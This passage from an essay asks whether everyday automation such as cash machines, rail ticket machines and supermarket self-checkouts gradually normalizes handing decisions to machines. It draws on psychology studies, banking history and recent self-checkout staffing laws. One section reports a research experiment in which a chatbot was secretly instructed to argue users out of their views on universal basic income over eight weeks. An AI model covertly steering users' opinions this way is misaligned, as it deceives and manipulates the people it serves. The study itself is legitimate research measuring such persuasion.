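Her second study followed smokers in Ontario, where a new law banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. The smokers estimated twice how much of their smoking they did in those places. Those who gave their second estimate after the law began said they had done less of their smoking there than they had first reported, while those who gave it just before the law began didn't change their answers. People seem to have made the loss smaller by revising their account of what they'd had. This is bad news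 for the toy model, because memory may not protect the old baseline as well as one would hope.

The third study covered Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Laurin surveyed Americans twice before it and once in the three days after. They became more positive about his presidency once he was in office, even if they had wanted another candidate or thought he had performed badly at the inauguration. The shift seemed to depend on how real the presidency now felt to them.

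Laurin concludes that polls about a proposed policy will overestimate how much opposition emerges once it takes effect. But millions of Americans joined the Women's March the day after Trump's inauguration to protest against him, so average opinion can soften while a large minority organizes. How much opinion softens also varies a lot by issue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, while the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage moved attitudes less.

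People can also respond to a restriction with reactance, the opposite of rationalization. Psychologists had good evidence for both responses long before they could predict which one to expect. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) proposed that the response depends on whether the restriction is certain, so that people talk themselves into a rule they know they are stuck with but fight one they see even a small chance of escaping.

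They first told 76 undergraduates that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing more. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that it would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, students who thought the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably, and those who thought it was only likely viewed them less favourably.

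Frequent drivers accounted for nearly all of this difference. Among them, certainty and uncertainty moved attitudes in opposite directions by almost the same amount (standardized coefficients of 0.41 and −0.40). Students who rarely drove showed neither reaction.

In the second experiment, 258 Americans read about a ban on using a phone while driving. This time, half read about a ban in the United States and half about one in India. Those who thought the American ban was certain played down how much they cared about using a phone at the wheel, and those who thought it was only probable played it up. The Indian ban produced neither effect, so people weren't simply inferring from the government's confidence that the ban was a good idea. Even a quite small chance that the law would fail was enough to make people play up how much they cared, and a reasonable chance had about the same effect.

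These studies are small. The first had about 25 students per group, and its overall evidence for reactance narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The theory is plausible, but relying heavily on it would be unwise.

If this theory is right, small steps have an advantage over large ones. A shopper usually learns that the staffed tills have gone when she walks into the shop, with no earlier vote or period when the change might not have happened. A proposal to hand the tax office to an AI would have to go through a legislature, and for months everyone would know that it could fail. On this theory, people would persuade themselves to accept the self-checkouts but oppose the AI. Telling people that AI will inevitably replace them might also make them like the idea more.

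The theory also predicts that acceptance could collapse quickly. Writing during the Arab Spring, Laurin and colleagues suggested that people rationalize a regime as long as it looks permanent and turn on it once they see a similar one fall. Similarly, a law that brought cashiers back in one state could make shoppers elsewhere angrier about not having them. Laurin and colleagues also doubt that people will accept every change that is certain to happen. For example, they don't expect that Americans would come to accept it if their government announced that it would arrange all marriages.

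The result for frequent drivers is a reason not to generalize from shoppers. Someone who buys milk twice a week loses little when a till closes, so she may not react strongly for or against it. The cashier has much more at stake, so we should expect her to react more strongly, whether for or against.

### Travellers without a ticket counter

The railway experiment in *Consequences of Forcing Consumers to Use Technology-Based Self-Service* comes closer to everyday automation. Reinders, Dabholkar and Frambach (2011) describe it in detail, in Dutch, in *De invloed van gedwongen gebruik van technology-based self-service*. They worked with the Dutch national railway, whose smaller stations already had ticket machines but no counter. They approached 4,000 customers, and 1,150 returned usable questionnaires.

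Reinders and colleagues had each customer read a scenario about buying a ticket or getting travel information, and randomly varied the options it offered. Some customers could use only a machine or only the internet, others could choose between two options, and the rest could choose between the machine, the internet and a staffed counter. The results for ticket buyers, on scales from 1 to 7, were as follows.

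| Average rating | No choice | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to using the self-service | 2.67 | 3.55 | 3.78 |
| Attitude to the railway | 3.14 | 4.36 | 5.04 |
| Intention to speak well of the railway | 3.12 | 4.20 | 4.98 |
| Intention to switch to other transport | 3.99 | 2.59 | 2.52 |

Having no choice lowered people's opinion of the railway even more than their opinion of the machine. They knew whom to blame, as they would not with bad weather. Taking away choice has also hurt companies in practice. Citibank, for example, had to back down after it tried to keep small depositors away from its tellers.

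Surprisingly, people who could choose between a machine and the internet, with no employee involved in either, were about as content as people who could choose between a machine and a counter (middle column). So they seem to have resented the lack of choice more than the lack of a human. If that holds generally, a company or government could avoid most of the resentment by offering a choice between machines. Under gradual disempowerment, people might feel quite free because they could choose among many AI systems for everything, even though humans were involved in hardly any decisions.

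Some of the travellers with no choice could turn to an employee if they needed help. The Dutch version is more cautious about this fallback than the English abstract, and reports that it undid only part of the harm of forced use. Having an employee to turn to therefore helps, but probably not as much as having a real choice at the start.

These results don't fit Laurin's theory well. The travellers with no choice faced a complete restriction, so they should have rationalized it, but they disliked it. One explanation is that they could still take the car, and many said they might. The effect of the fallback is harder to explain. Laurin and colleagues treat an incomplete restriction as less than absolute, so it should provoke more reactance, but the fallback made the restriction less complete and improved people's attitudes. Laurin's experiments varied only how certain a restriction was. Perhaps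 partly easing a restriction reduces reactance, even though making it less certain increases reactance.

Reinders and colleagues also asked customers about their past experience with self-service. Those who had used more kinds were more positive about the one in the scenario, as the spillover hypothesis predicts. But the researchers did not assign that experience, so the result could also arise because people who like machines use more of them.

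Later work found the opposite. In *ESB* (2010), a Dutch economics journal, Reinders summarized a survey of 267 people in which customers with a lot of self-service experience were less satisfied with a new self-service system than beginners were. He thinks they expected more and so were more disappointed. Reinders, Frambach and Kleijnen (2015), in *Mandatory use of technology-based self-service*, also report a more negative result for people who knew the service well than for novices. Familiarity may make people more willing to try the next machine but less satisfied with it once they have.

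The railway experiment can't show what happens after the first encounter, because its participants only imagined one trip and filled in a questionnaire. A year later, some of them might have been happy with the ticket machine, or so used to disliking it that they no longer mentioned it.

### Eight weeks of small pushes

If small encounters with machines slowly wear down people's objections, other small influences may add up too. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this for political arguments. They built a chatbot with web search and most of the other features of commercial chatbots, and paid registered voters in three American states to use it for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups for another eight weeks.

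One group kept the ordinary chatbot. A second group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The third group used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

The eight weeks of hints moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hints would have shifted about 1 vote in 100 and the conversation about 21 in 100.

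Although Velez and colleagues tried to steer people towards economic topics, 40% of the second group never had a conversation in which basic income came up. But too few hints can't be the whole explanation, because weekly surveys showed no sign of an effect building up. Users whose earlier conversations had suggested more openings for the subject went on to have more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet their opinions moved no further. The users were also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

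This is indirect evidence about everyday automation, because a self-checkout changes what people do without presenting an argument, unlike a chatbot that hints at the merits of basic income. Eight weeks is also very short compared with the five years people took to get used to cold weather. Still, the result should lower our confidence in any version of the hypothesis in which small influences simply accumulate, since here they seem to have mostly faded or had no noticeable effect.

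The first four weeks of the study are in some ways more relevant, because people were getting used to the chatbot through tasks such as planning trips, checking political claims and looking up economic data. Over that month, their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, and their rating of the experience rose from 3.75 to 3.90. We would expect this if using a machine makes people warm to it, but the rises were small and there was no comparison group of people who hadn't used the chatbot. The month also wasn't a pure test of familiarity, because the researchers were paying people to use the chatbot and ran a separate test of persuasion in the third week. In that test, they paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions to present social media favourably to a randomly chosen part of the group and to give the rest a balanced view. The favourable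 version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations.

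## Historical case: cash machines and bank tellers

Experiments on persuasion and lost choices last a few months at most, whereas cash machines have been in use since 1967. In that time, people distrusted the machines and then got used to them, and customers at two American banks found that the bank wanted to keep them away from the tellers. The evidence comes mostly from newspapers, trade magazines and the banks themselves, so it is a better record of what customers did than of what they thought.

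### Winning customers over

The first attempt failed. Around 1960 the inventor Luther Simjian placed his Bankograph, which took deposits but couldn't pay out cash, in a few New York branches of the bank that later became Citibank. He supposedly said that only prostitutes and gamblers used it, because they didn't want to face a teller, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The ATM is Dead. Long Live the ATM!*

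Barclays installed its first cash dispenser in Enfield, north London, in June 1967, and a Swedish machine and another British one followed within weeks. Unions were pressing British banks to close on Saturdays, and the machines offered a way to keep serving customers after the staff went home.

Customers had good reasons to stay away. *How the ATM revolutionized retail banking* (Bátiz-Lazo, 2013) calls the early machines "clunky, unfriendly, and inflexible". They could only dispense cash, and they often broke down. Some kept the customer's token, which the bank later posted back.

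American banks tried to persuade customers to use cash machines. By 1977 some were giving out coupons for hamburgers and ice cream with their cards, one had hired Leonard Nimoy of *Star Trek*, and others paid staff 25 to 75 cents for each customer they talked into using a machine. It didn't always work. A Detroit artist told the *New York Times* that year that she preferred the woman at the teller's window, who at least "doesn't die in the middle of a transaction".

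During 1977, Citibank installed at least two cash machines in every New York branch. John Reed, who ran its consumer business, insisted on the second machine because any one could fail and the bank had promised service around the clock, according to Citigroup's *Focus shifts to retail banking*.

Smith (2023), in *The Cash Machine Is Blue And Green*, puts the turning point in February 1978, when a snowstorm shut New York's bank branches. People still needed money for groceries, the machines still worked, and their use rose by 20%. Citibank built advertisements around the storm. A 20% rise can't have won over the whole city, and Smith doesn't say whether it lasted, but the storm showed New Yorkers that they could get cash from a machine when the branches were closed.

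A few years later, 468 Citibank machines were handling about 30% of the bank's consumer business at half the cost of a human teller, according to Time's *The Savings Revolution*. The bank's chairman, Walter Wriston, said "People love them," but he was not a neutral judge. In *Early “Frictions” in the Transition towards Cashless Payments*, Bátiz-Lazo and Buckley (2021) also date the machines' acceptance to the early 1980s, though by acceptance they seem to mean wide use, which is easier to find in the records than approval.

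Customers took about fifteen years to accept cash machines, and the machines improved during that time. By 1982 a New Yorker could use one at midnight. It was connected to the bank's computer, took deposits and moved money between accounts. If it broke, there was another beside it, and a customer who didn't like either machine could see a teller in the morning. Any of these things could have changed her mind, even if she hadn't grown used to the machines. People who accept a machine because it has improved have no particular reason to welcome a worse one.

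Habit probably played a part too. Customers had to learn to remember a PIN, serve themselves and trust a machine with their money, according to a history of the cash machine on the news site IOL. That experience would have made telephone and internet banking less strange when they arrived, though this kind of spillover was only from one way of banking to another.

### Citibank's $5,000 rule

By 1983 Citibank's customers were used to cash machines, and the bank tried to stop most customers from using tellers. It reserved tellers for people with at least $5,000 in their accounts (more than $15,000 in today's money) and made everyone else queue for a machine.

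The Christian Science Monitor's *A tale of two banks* (1983), a comment published that May, compared Citibank's rule with the story of a bank in Easton, Massachusetts, that schoolchildren had run very successfully with only human tellers. State examiners had just closed the children's bank for operating without a charter, and the banking commissioner was already trying to make amends to them. The newspaper complained that nobody was making amends to Citibank's small depositors.

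By the following March the bank had given in. Siegel's trade magazine article *The Computer That Calls Itself A Bank* reports that critics of the bank's "cold-bloodedness had a field day" until it did. John Heilshorn, a bank executive, played down the affair as a public relations miscalculation.

The retreat doesn't seem to have hurt adoption of the machines. Siegel counted more than 600 of them, handling over 70 million transactions a year, and Citibank was planning a new generation that could open accounts and sell certificates of deposit. Customers could evidently make millions of transactions on the machines and still object when using them became compulsory, which fits the Dutch railway experiment on forced use.

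But the rule both took away a choice and implied that people with less than $5,000 weren't worth a teller's time. If Citibank had sent every customer to the machines, people might have minded less, or they might have minded more because rich customers would have complained too. Siegel also wrote about critics rather than customers, so we don't know how many small depositors were angry.

### Three dollars to see a teller

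In 1995 First Chicago began charging some customers $3 to use a teller, rather than banning them from doing so. Whether a customer paid depended on the type of account they chose and how they used it. In return, the bank offered free use of more than 500 cash machines and dropped its fee for deposits made at them. Robin Foote, a senior vice president, argued that customers with large balances were subsidising those who kept small ones and insisted on doing everything in person, as American Banker's *Banking's entitlement program* reports.

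The Consumer Federation of America and a member of Congress attacked the teller fee, and Jay Leno joked about it on television. Several competing Chicago banks began paying customers who came to see a teller, and some reported a surge in new accounts within a week, according to the Roanoke Times' *Rivals have a ball with new teller fee* (1995).

First Chicago scaled back its teller fees in stages. It lowered the savings balance required for unlimited free teller visits from $5,000 to $2,500 and raised the number of free visits for other customers from two a month to four, according to American Banker's *1st National of Chicago Backs Away From Controversial Teller-Use Fees*. In 1996 it cut the fee on most accounts. One industry executive thought the bank was afraid of losing the customers of NBD, a bank it had merged with.

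The fee still seems to have worked. More than 80% of bank customers in an industry survey had said they would leave a bank that charged for tellers, but First Chicago reported losing very few. Over the year, the share of its transactions made by machine or telephone rose from 75% to 80%. These figures come from American Banker's *First Chicago NBD to Cut Its Controversial Teller Fee on Most Accounts*. An opinion column in American Banker added that deposits at the machines had more than doubled and that 91.5% of customers held an account with the teller fee. It concluded that the new arrangement had been "embraced warmly" by customers.

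People's use of the account doesn't show that they approved of it. They may have chosen it because it was free if they stayed away from the tellers. Moving to another bank was also a nuisance, and most people had presumably never wanted to see a teller very often. Laurin would expect the gap between the 80% who said they'd leave and the few who did, since she thinks polls about a proposed policy overestimate the opposition to it. We would also see this gap if a lot of people disliked the fee but couldn't be bothered to fight it.

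In December 2002, First Chicago's successor, Bank One, scrapped the remaining teller fee, partly to win back disgruntled local customers (Associated Press, 2002). More than 400,000 account holders were still subject to the fee, and rival banks were building branches nearby, according to *Bank One eliminates teller fee, acknowledges importance of the branch* (ATM Marketplace, 2002). This makes it less likely that customers had become content with the fee. Seven years should have been long enough to get used to a $3 charge, if people do so as fast as they stop remarking on cold weather. Some of the complaints were probably about other things, since the bank was trying to improve its service generally.

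In Chicago, competition hurt the bank that tried to drop its human staff, because rivals could win customers by offering them a person. Duvenaud expects competition to force organizations to do so, whatever anyone would prefer. Citibank wanted customers to use the machines as much as First Chicago did, but it had already learned that rivals could win customers with human service. American Banker's *Trying to Strike Happy Pricing Balance* reports that within a month of First Chicago's announcement, Citibank dropped most of its charges for electronic banking and said it had no plans to limit or charge for visits to tellers.

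### Why the tellers stayed, and then left

Banks kept employing tellers throughout this period. The economist James Bessen gives the best-known explanation in *Toil and Technology* (2015). Cash machines took over much of the cash handling, so a branch in the average American urban market needed only 13 tellers in 2004, down from 20 in 1988. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks competing for market share opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Tellers' remaining work also became more valuable, because a teller who knew a small-business owner could sell her a loan.

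Bessen's figures imply that urban teller jobs fell by about 7% between 1988 and 2004. For every 100 urban branches in 1988, with 20 tellers each, there were 143 in 2004, with 13 tellers each, so the number of tellers fell from 2,000 to 1,859. That is a small loss given that cash machines were expected to eliminate the job, and Bessen's national count of tellers didn't fall.

Bessen's figures don't show whether cash machines caused the growth in branches. Many states were relaxing their limits on bank branches in the 1980s and 1990s, as the economics blog Conversable Economist notes. If all 43 extra branches would have opened anyway, there would have been 2,860 tellers without cash machines, so the machines eliminated about 1,000 jobs and the looser rules happened to offset most of the loss. If the machines were the reason for every new branch, they eliminated only about 140 jobs.

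Bessen's broader point holds up better. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), he distinguishes automating some of a job's tasks from automating all of them. Partial automation can make a service so much cheaper that people buy more of it and employment rises, whereas complete automation always eliminates jobs. Of the 271 occupations he examined from the 1950 American census, only one, elevator operator, had disappeared mainly because of automation.

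The number of tellers did eventually fall. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted more than half a million in 2010 and fewer than 400,000 in 2022, and the number of branches fell too. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, attributes the decline to the smartphone and argues that replacing workers takes much more than automating their tasks. Adam Schickling (2026) makes much the same case in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, an article in *Fortune*. Cash machines took over one task inside the branch, while mobile banking removed the reason to go there, and a cheaper branch is no use to a bank if customers don't visit it. The share of bank customers who said that branches were their main way of banking fell from 36% in 2007 to 9% in 2025.

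Schickling adds that the phone needed help from the law, since Congress had given electronic signatures the same standing as ink ones in 2000.

The later decline in tellers matters more for gradual disempowerment than the famous part of the story. Citibank and First Chicago tried to push customers away from tellers, and both had to back down. Phones drew customers away without a rule or a fee. Millions of people each found it easier to check a balance at home, and the country ended up with far fewer tellers, an outcome nobody had proposed to them. In 1995, a customer who still wanted a teller could switch banks and be paid for it, but she now has fewer places to find one. This resembles the pattern Winner described. Still, these customers lost a service but kept their votes, their money and their choice of bank.

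### The teller as an argument about AI

Politicians and economists have used the cash machine to support opposing views of how automation affects jobs. In 2011 President Obama gave it as an example of how businesses had learned to manage with fewer workers. After Bessen published his figures, it became a favourite example of automation that had not reduced employment. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* (2019) used the survival of bank tellers to show that people can still have a job after a machine is brought in to do their work.

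The story is now about AI. Stephen Moore (2026), in *What Bank ATMs Teach Us About AI*, a newspaper column by a former adviser to President Trump, retells Bessen's account and predicts that AI will disrupt many jobs but make life better for most people. He grants that teller jobs later declined, but blames smartphones and cashless payment rather than the cash machine. This is fair to the cash machine, but it wouldn't comfort a teller much, since she would have lost her job to a machine either way. (Moore mentions that he used AI to help write the column.)

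Schickling considers the whole history, including what happened after the cash machine, and still thinks fears of widespread job loss from AI are overblown. He thinks AI resembles the cash machine of the 1980s more than the phone of the 2010s, because it automates tasks while leaving most work organized as before. But he also says that serious disruption would come once companies reorganized around the technology. His reassurance therefore depends on which stage AI has reached, and a reader could accept all his history and still worry about the next stage.

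This kind of reassurance might itself make people more accepting of AI. If so, everyday automation matters in a different way from the one the hypothesis describes. Moore reminds his readers that almost all of them use cash machines, and asks whether anyone would want to go back to a time before them. He is using their comfort with an old machine as evidence about a new one. For this to work, people only need to like cash machines and find the comparison convincing, even if years of withdrawing cash never changed their attitude to AI.

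An open argument may do more than quiet exposure, as it did in the chatbot experiment by Velez and colleagues. But a newspaper column, which can't respond to its readers, is weaker than a conversation, and neither Moore nor Schickling offers evidence that readers come away calmer.

The reassurance could also backfire. Someone who hears that the tellers survived, and later finds out they didn't, has reason to distrust the next person who tells her not to worry. Researchers could test this cheaply by telling one randomly chosen group the story up to 2004 and another the story up to 2025, then asking both what they think of AI.

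The story of bank tellers, even if entirely true, is only evidence about jobs. Gradual disempowerment is also about who makes decisions, and the story provides almost no evidence about that.

### One machine and one task

The cash machine spread through rich countries alongside credit cards, home computers and looser banking rules. If Americans trusted computers more in 1990 than in 1970, the cash machine may have contributed, or they may have come to trust computers by using them at work. Since we can't observe those decades without cash machines, the best alternative would be to compare towns that got them early with similar towns that got them late. This would require surveys from the time that asked residents about other kinds of automation.

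The case is also famous because the machine succeeded. The "Hinky Dinky" terminals, named after the Nebraska grocery chain that first housed them in 1974, get little attention. Shop employees ran them, and customers used them to deposit money into their savings accounts and withdraw it. Bátiz-Lazo and Buckley count about 160 such networks across the United States before the savings banks abandoned them for cash machines and credit cards. Anyone who studies only the machines that lasted will find that people usually come to accept machines.

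A cash machine does very little. It gives a customer her own money under rules she understands, and she can immediately check the amount. It doesn't decide whether she should get a loan. Banks were hiring more loan officers while the machines spread, so people who had learned to trust a machine with their cash could still expect to discuss a mortgage with a person.

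## Recent case: supermarket self-checkout

Unlike a cash machine, which counts the money itself, a self-checkout leaves the scanning and packing to the customer. A shop can therefore do without a cashier only if shoppers agree to do this work unpaid. Most have gone along with this, but since 2025 several American cities and one state have passed laws against running the machines without enough staff. Grocery workers led the campaign for these laws.

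### How many people use it

American chains first tried self-checkout in the 1990s. *Pseudo-Automation* (Moradi, Levy and Cheyre, 2025) reports that the share of supermarkets with the machines rose from 6% in 1999 to 38% in 2003, and rose again during the pandemic, when shops were short of workers and wanted to limit contact between people. It also cites a later industry estimate that 96% of American grocery stores offer self-checkout and that it handles 29% of grocery transactions.

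Broderick's October 2026 figure of more than half is hard to reconcile with this, since nearly all grocery stores have the machines. Use may have grown fast, or the two sources may have counted different kinds of shop.

Neither figure distinguishes shoppers who choose self-checkout from those who use it because they can't find an open cashier. A woman who monitors self-checkouts at a big-box store in Georgia told Moradi and colleagues that the machines there get far more customers than the staffed tills "because we have way less cashiers".

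Shops that run both options side by side give a better idea of what people choose. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and Pääsky (2018), in *How to Check Out?*, studied three such supermarkets in Helsinki, all from one chain. The manager of one hoped that 30% of checkouts would go through the machines, but the figure stayed between 25% and 27%. At another it was as low as 20%. Finns in 2018 may have been less used to the machines than Americans are now, but the gap is large enough to suggest that closed tills account for a good part of the American share.

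### The customer as cashier

Moradi and colleagues call self-checkout "pseudo-automation" because it moves the cashier's main tasks from a paid employee to an unpaid, untrained customer, rather than having a machine do them.

Shops moved work onto customers long before self-checkout. In the nineteenth century a customer gave a clerk a list, and the clerk measured out and packed the goods. In 1916 Clarence Saunders opened the first Piggly Wiggly, where customers took things off the shelves themselves. Hardly anyone now thinks of collecting their own groceries as work that the shop used to do. The normalization is nearly complete, though Saunders's customers also benefited because they could look at the goods and choose for themselves.

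The benefit to shoppers is less clear. Moradi and colleagues treat self-checkout as an example of what the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call "so-so technology", which reduces the demand for workers without making anything much cheaper or better.

To find out what happened to the cashiers who remained, Moradi and colleagues interviewed 22 current and former cashiers in 15 states. They found the first ten through a workers' rights group and an online forum called "retailhell". They worried that these people might be unusually dissatisfied, so they recruited the other twelve through a Facebook advertisement, who gave much the same answers.

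Attendants now dealt with several customers at once, whereas cashiers had served one at a time. Nearly every conversation started with a problem, such as a weight sensor that had stopped the sale because someone moved a bag. Work at the ordinary tills became harder too, because people with a few items went to the machines and left the cashiers with the $400 trolleys. Some managers also timed the cashiers.

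Attendants had become guards as well. One customer who had rung up the wrong lemons called a cashier over. When the cashier noticed two unpaid items in her bag and asked whether she meant to pay for them, the customer swore at the cashier. To avoid such scenes, cashiers often blame the machine, even when they suspect theft. Customers usually answer, "Stupid computers," according to a dollar-store worker in New York.

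Shoppers regularly hear from staff that the machine is unreliable, which seems unlikely to build trust in automation. But blaming the machine probably makes it easier to live with, because staff and shoppers can complain about it together when the shopper might otherwise feel accused. Moradi and colleagues point out that a more accurate machine could make the job nastier, since nobody would believe the excuse.

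The cashiers knew that the machines threatened their jobs, but they talked more about their daily work. One had heard of a walk-out at another branch. When an employee retired from a small shop on a military base, the manager asked for a replacement, but his boss installed a self-checkout and joked, "Here's your third employee." Nobody lost a job, so nobody had an obvious reason to protest. At a health-food shop, the budget for till staff shrank, but no one's hours fell because the shop had never found enough people to use the whole budget. This kind of displacement is easy to miss, and the interviews also leave out the people displacement hit hardest, because everyone in the sample had kept working after the machines came.

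The machines still need people around them. Katzenbach, Pentzold and Viejo Otero (2024), in *Smoothing Out Smart Tech's Rough Edges*, argue that this human help is a permanent part of automation. If they are right, ordinary workers would keep some of the influence that comes from being needed. But the technology is improving quickly, so the need for help may not last, and the help can come from workers far from the shop. Amazon built shops where cameras record what customers take, so that they can leave without visiting a till. Moradi and colleagues cite a news report that about 1,000 workers in India had to check roughly 70% of those sales in 2022. Amazon denied that reviewers were watching shoppers from afar and said the workers were labelling data for its AI.

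### How people settle on a till

*Consumer acceptance of self-service checkouts in Estonian retail market* (Kerem and Saar, 2020) reports that on weekday evenings in Tallinn, ten to fifteen people queued for each cashier while the self-checkout area stood empty, although the machines had been there for several years. For these shoppers, the process by which everyday automation leads to disempowerment fails at the first step, because they weren't using the machines.

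Kerem and Saar interviewed ten regular users, all women, and took five non-users shopping. Each non-user tried both a hand-held scanner to carry around the shop and a machine near the exit.

Most of the regular users said they used self-checkout almost automatically. They no longer considered going to a cashier, and their only conscious decision was to avoid shops without self-checkout. The non-users had formed a habit too. They were curious when the machines were new, but put off trying them and then stopped thinking about it. One, aged 24, was afraid of being humiliated in front of other customers if she got stuck.

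On the shopping trips, three of the five found the scanner surprisingly easy, while the other two managed it but thought a cashier would have been quicker. Afterwards, only three meant to use self-checkout again. Kerem and Saar advise shops to win people over soon after installing the machines, because each refusal makes the next one easier. Familiarity can therefore reinforce avoidance as well as use, and a person who keeps walking past a machine may stop noticing it.

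The Helsinki researchers studied people closer to the moment of choice. They watched 69 shoppers pick a till, interviewed them in exchange for a chocolate bar, and sorted them into four types.

| Type of shopper | Number | Average age | Attention to the checkout area (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitually uses a cashier | 12 | 49.5 | 4.6 |
| Habitually uses self-checkout | 11 | 41.4 | 1.7 |
| Decides on the spot | 44 | 34.2 | 5.7 |
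| Drifts to the nearest till | 2 | 26.5 | low |

The two drifters seemed surprised by the questions because they hadn't realised they were choosing anything. They come closest in these studies to Winner's sleepwalkers. Far more people looked at the queues and took the shorter one. The researchers aimed for similar numbers of shoppers from the tills and the machines, so the table doesn't show how common each type is among shoppers in general.

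Several habitual cashier users wanted to protect cashiers' jobs, as some shoppers in Stovner's Norwegian thesis did. Others had no strong reason and said they didn't use self-checkout because they never had. Habits could also change for reasons unrelated to automation. One woman had used self-checkout all the time until she had a baby, then went back to the cashier because the machines were awkward with a pushchair.

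Rinta-Kahila and colleagues also draw on Wang and colleagues, who found that people keep using self-checkout at first for considered reasons, then because of how it makes them feel, and finally out of habit. As the habit forms, people's attitudes predict their behavior less well. A shopper's use of self-checkout may therefore reveal less about her opinion of it after ten years than after one month.

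### From Oregon to Rhode Island

In 2019 the Oregon AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, proposed a ballot initiative to limit grocery stores to two self-checkouts each. The initiative never reached the November 2020 ballot, according to *From Long Beach to Providence* (Rosenquist and Stilley, 2026), a briefing from a law firm that advises employers.

Shops then began to have doubts too. In December 2023, *Self-checkout technology faces a reckoning* (D'Innocenzio, 2023) described the machines' troubles in the middle of the Christmas rush. Target, Walmart and Dollar General all cut back on self-checkout, often blaming theft and other losses. In October 2026, *Retailers are pulling back from self-checkout after years of theft* (TechSpot, 2026) reported that only about a third of surveyed retailers planned to invest in self-checkout that year, significantly fewer than in 2025.

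The case shows that businesses will bring people back when a machine costs more than it saves, even without public resistance. But Duvenaud's argument about competition concerns machines that do a job better than people, and self-checkout often does it worse.

The unions tried again in 2024, backing a California bill, SB 1446, that would have required one employee for every two self-checkouts. Its supporters, including the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), which represents grocery workers, talked mainly about jobs. The bill failed in the state Assembly.

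In April 2025 the city council in Long Beach, California, took up the same idea, but now the main argument was theft. The city manager's memo, *Grocery Store and Drug Retail Establishment Staffing Requirements Item Follow Up* (Modica, 2025), suggests one reason for the change. To survive a court challenge, the city would have to show a reasonable factual connection between the rule and public safety. Arguing that the rule would save cashiers' jobs wouldn't have helped much with that, so the official grounds may not reflect what supporters cared about most.

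The evidence linking self-checkout to theft was weak. Supporters cited an international survey of 93 retailers, in which self-checkout accounted for 20% to 25% of losses. Modica found no local data linking theft to the machines. Reported petty theft in the city had fallen 11.1% from the same part of 2024, though he said this might reflect less reporting or new state laws. The council still approved the ordinance on 12 August 2025, and it took effect on 21 September, according to Seyfarth (2025), another law firm.

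The terms, as LAist's *Long Beach stores get new staffing rules* sets them out, apply to larger grocery and drug stores. These shops must:

- have one employee for every three self-checkouts;
- open a staffed till before they open any machine;
- limit self-checkout to 15 items;
- keep goods that need identification, or that the shop locks up, away from the machines;
- put up a sign explaining the rules.

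Derek Smith of UFCW Local 324, which sponsored the ordinance, said that workers had sometimes watched five or six machines each, which left customers waiting for help and made stealing easy. UFCW Local 324's *Workers, Community Applaud Long Beach City Council Action on Regulating Self-Checkout* reports that council members also spoke of threats and violence against staff. Nate Rose of the California Grocers Association rejected the theft argument, because most shops tell employees not to intervene when someone steals. He also warned that the rules would make shopping less convenient and perhaps more expensive.

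The cashiers Moradi and colleagues interviewed partly support both men. Shops generally told them not to confront thieves, but the cashiers also thought that people stole more readily when one attendant had to watch a whole row of machines.

Two neighbouring cities followed. Costa Mesa approved a similar ordinance on 17 February 2026 and will review it in 2027, according to the City of Costa Mesa's *Self-Checkout Ordinance* (2026). Santa Ana's council voted unanimously for one on 19 May. In Santa Ana, the union argued that too much self-checkout leaves older and disabled shoppers waiting for help, as FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Santa Ana votes to restrict fully automated self-checkouts* reports. Rachel Michelin, president of the California Retailers Association, said the vote would raise prices for families and called it a ban on self-checkout, although the ordinance's text does not ban it.

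Victor Romero, a meat cutter, was one of the union members who spoke up in Santa Ana. He objected to "technology that is designed to replace us", although self-checkout does not do his job. This is a small sign that objections can spread beyond the workers whose tasks are automated, at least among members of the same union.

Rhode Island enacted the first statewide self-checkout law on 18 June 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Restrictions on Self-Service Checkout Stations Act* (2026) requires one staffed till in operation for every three machines in operation, so a shop running six machines needs two cashiers at tills. Grocery Dive, a trade publication, instead describes the law as requiring one worker to staff every three self-checkouts. The act also bars an employee monitoring the machines from having any other duties at the same time. A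 first violation brings a written warning, and fines for later violations can't exceed $500 a day.

The ratio doesn't apply before 8 a.m. or after 8 p.m., so a shopper at 9 p.m. may still find every staffed till closed.

In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *President Lawson, Rep. Cotter bill to establish limits on grocery self-checkouts signed* (2026), the sponsors cited jobs, working hours, frustrated elderly customers and the freedom to choose a human cashier. Representative Megan Cotter also said that the companies "no doubt hope the public will just slowly continue to accept" the machines. She was describing the normalization hypothesis, and she gave it as a reason to act.

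The campaign is still spreading, with mixed results. Bills in Connecticut and Washington died when the 2026 sessions ended, while others were pending that summer in Massachusetts, Ohio and New York City. In October, a San Francisco supervisor proposed an ordinance requiring one human cashier for every three machines (Hughes, 2026, *SF supe proposes ordinance*).

### Long Beach a year later

The Long Beach ordinance didn't require stores to close their self-checkout lanes, but ten of the 13 affected stores that the city heard from closed them completely, and the other three restricted them. The city published these accounts from store managers and company representatives in August 2026, according to Donegan (2026) in *Monday Morning Coffee*, a local newsletter.

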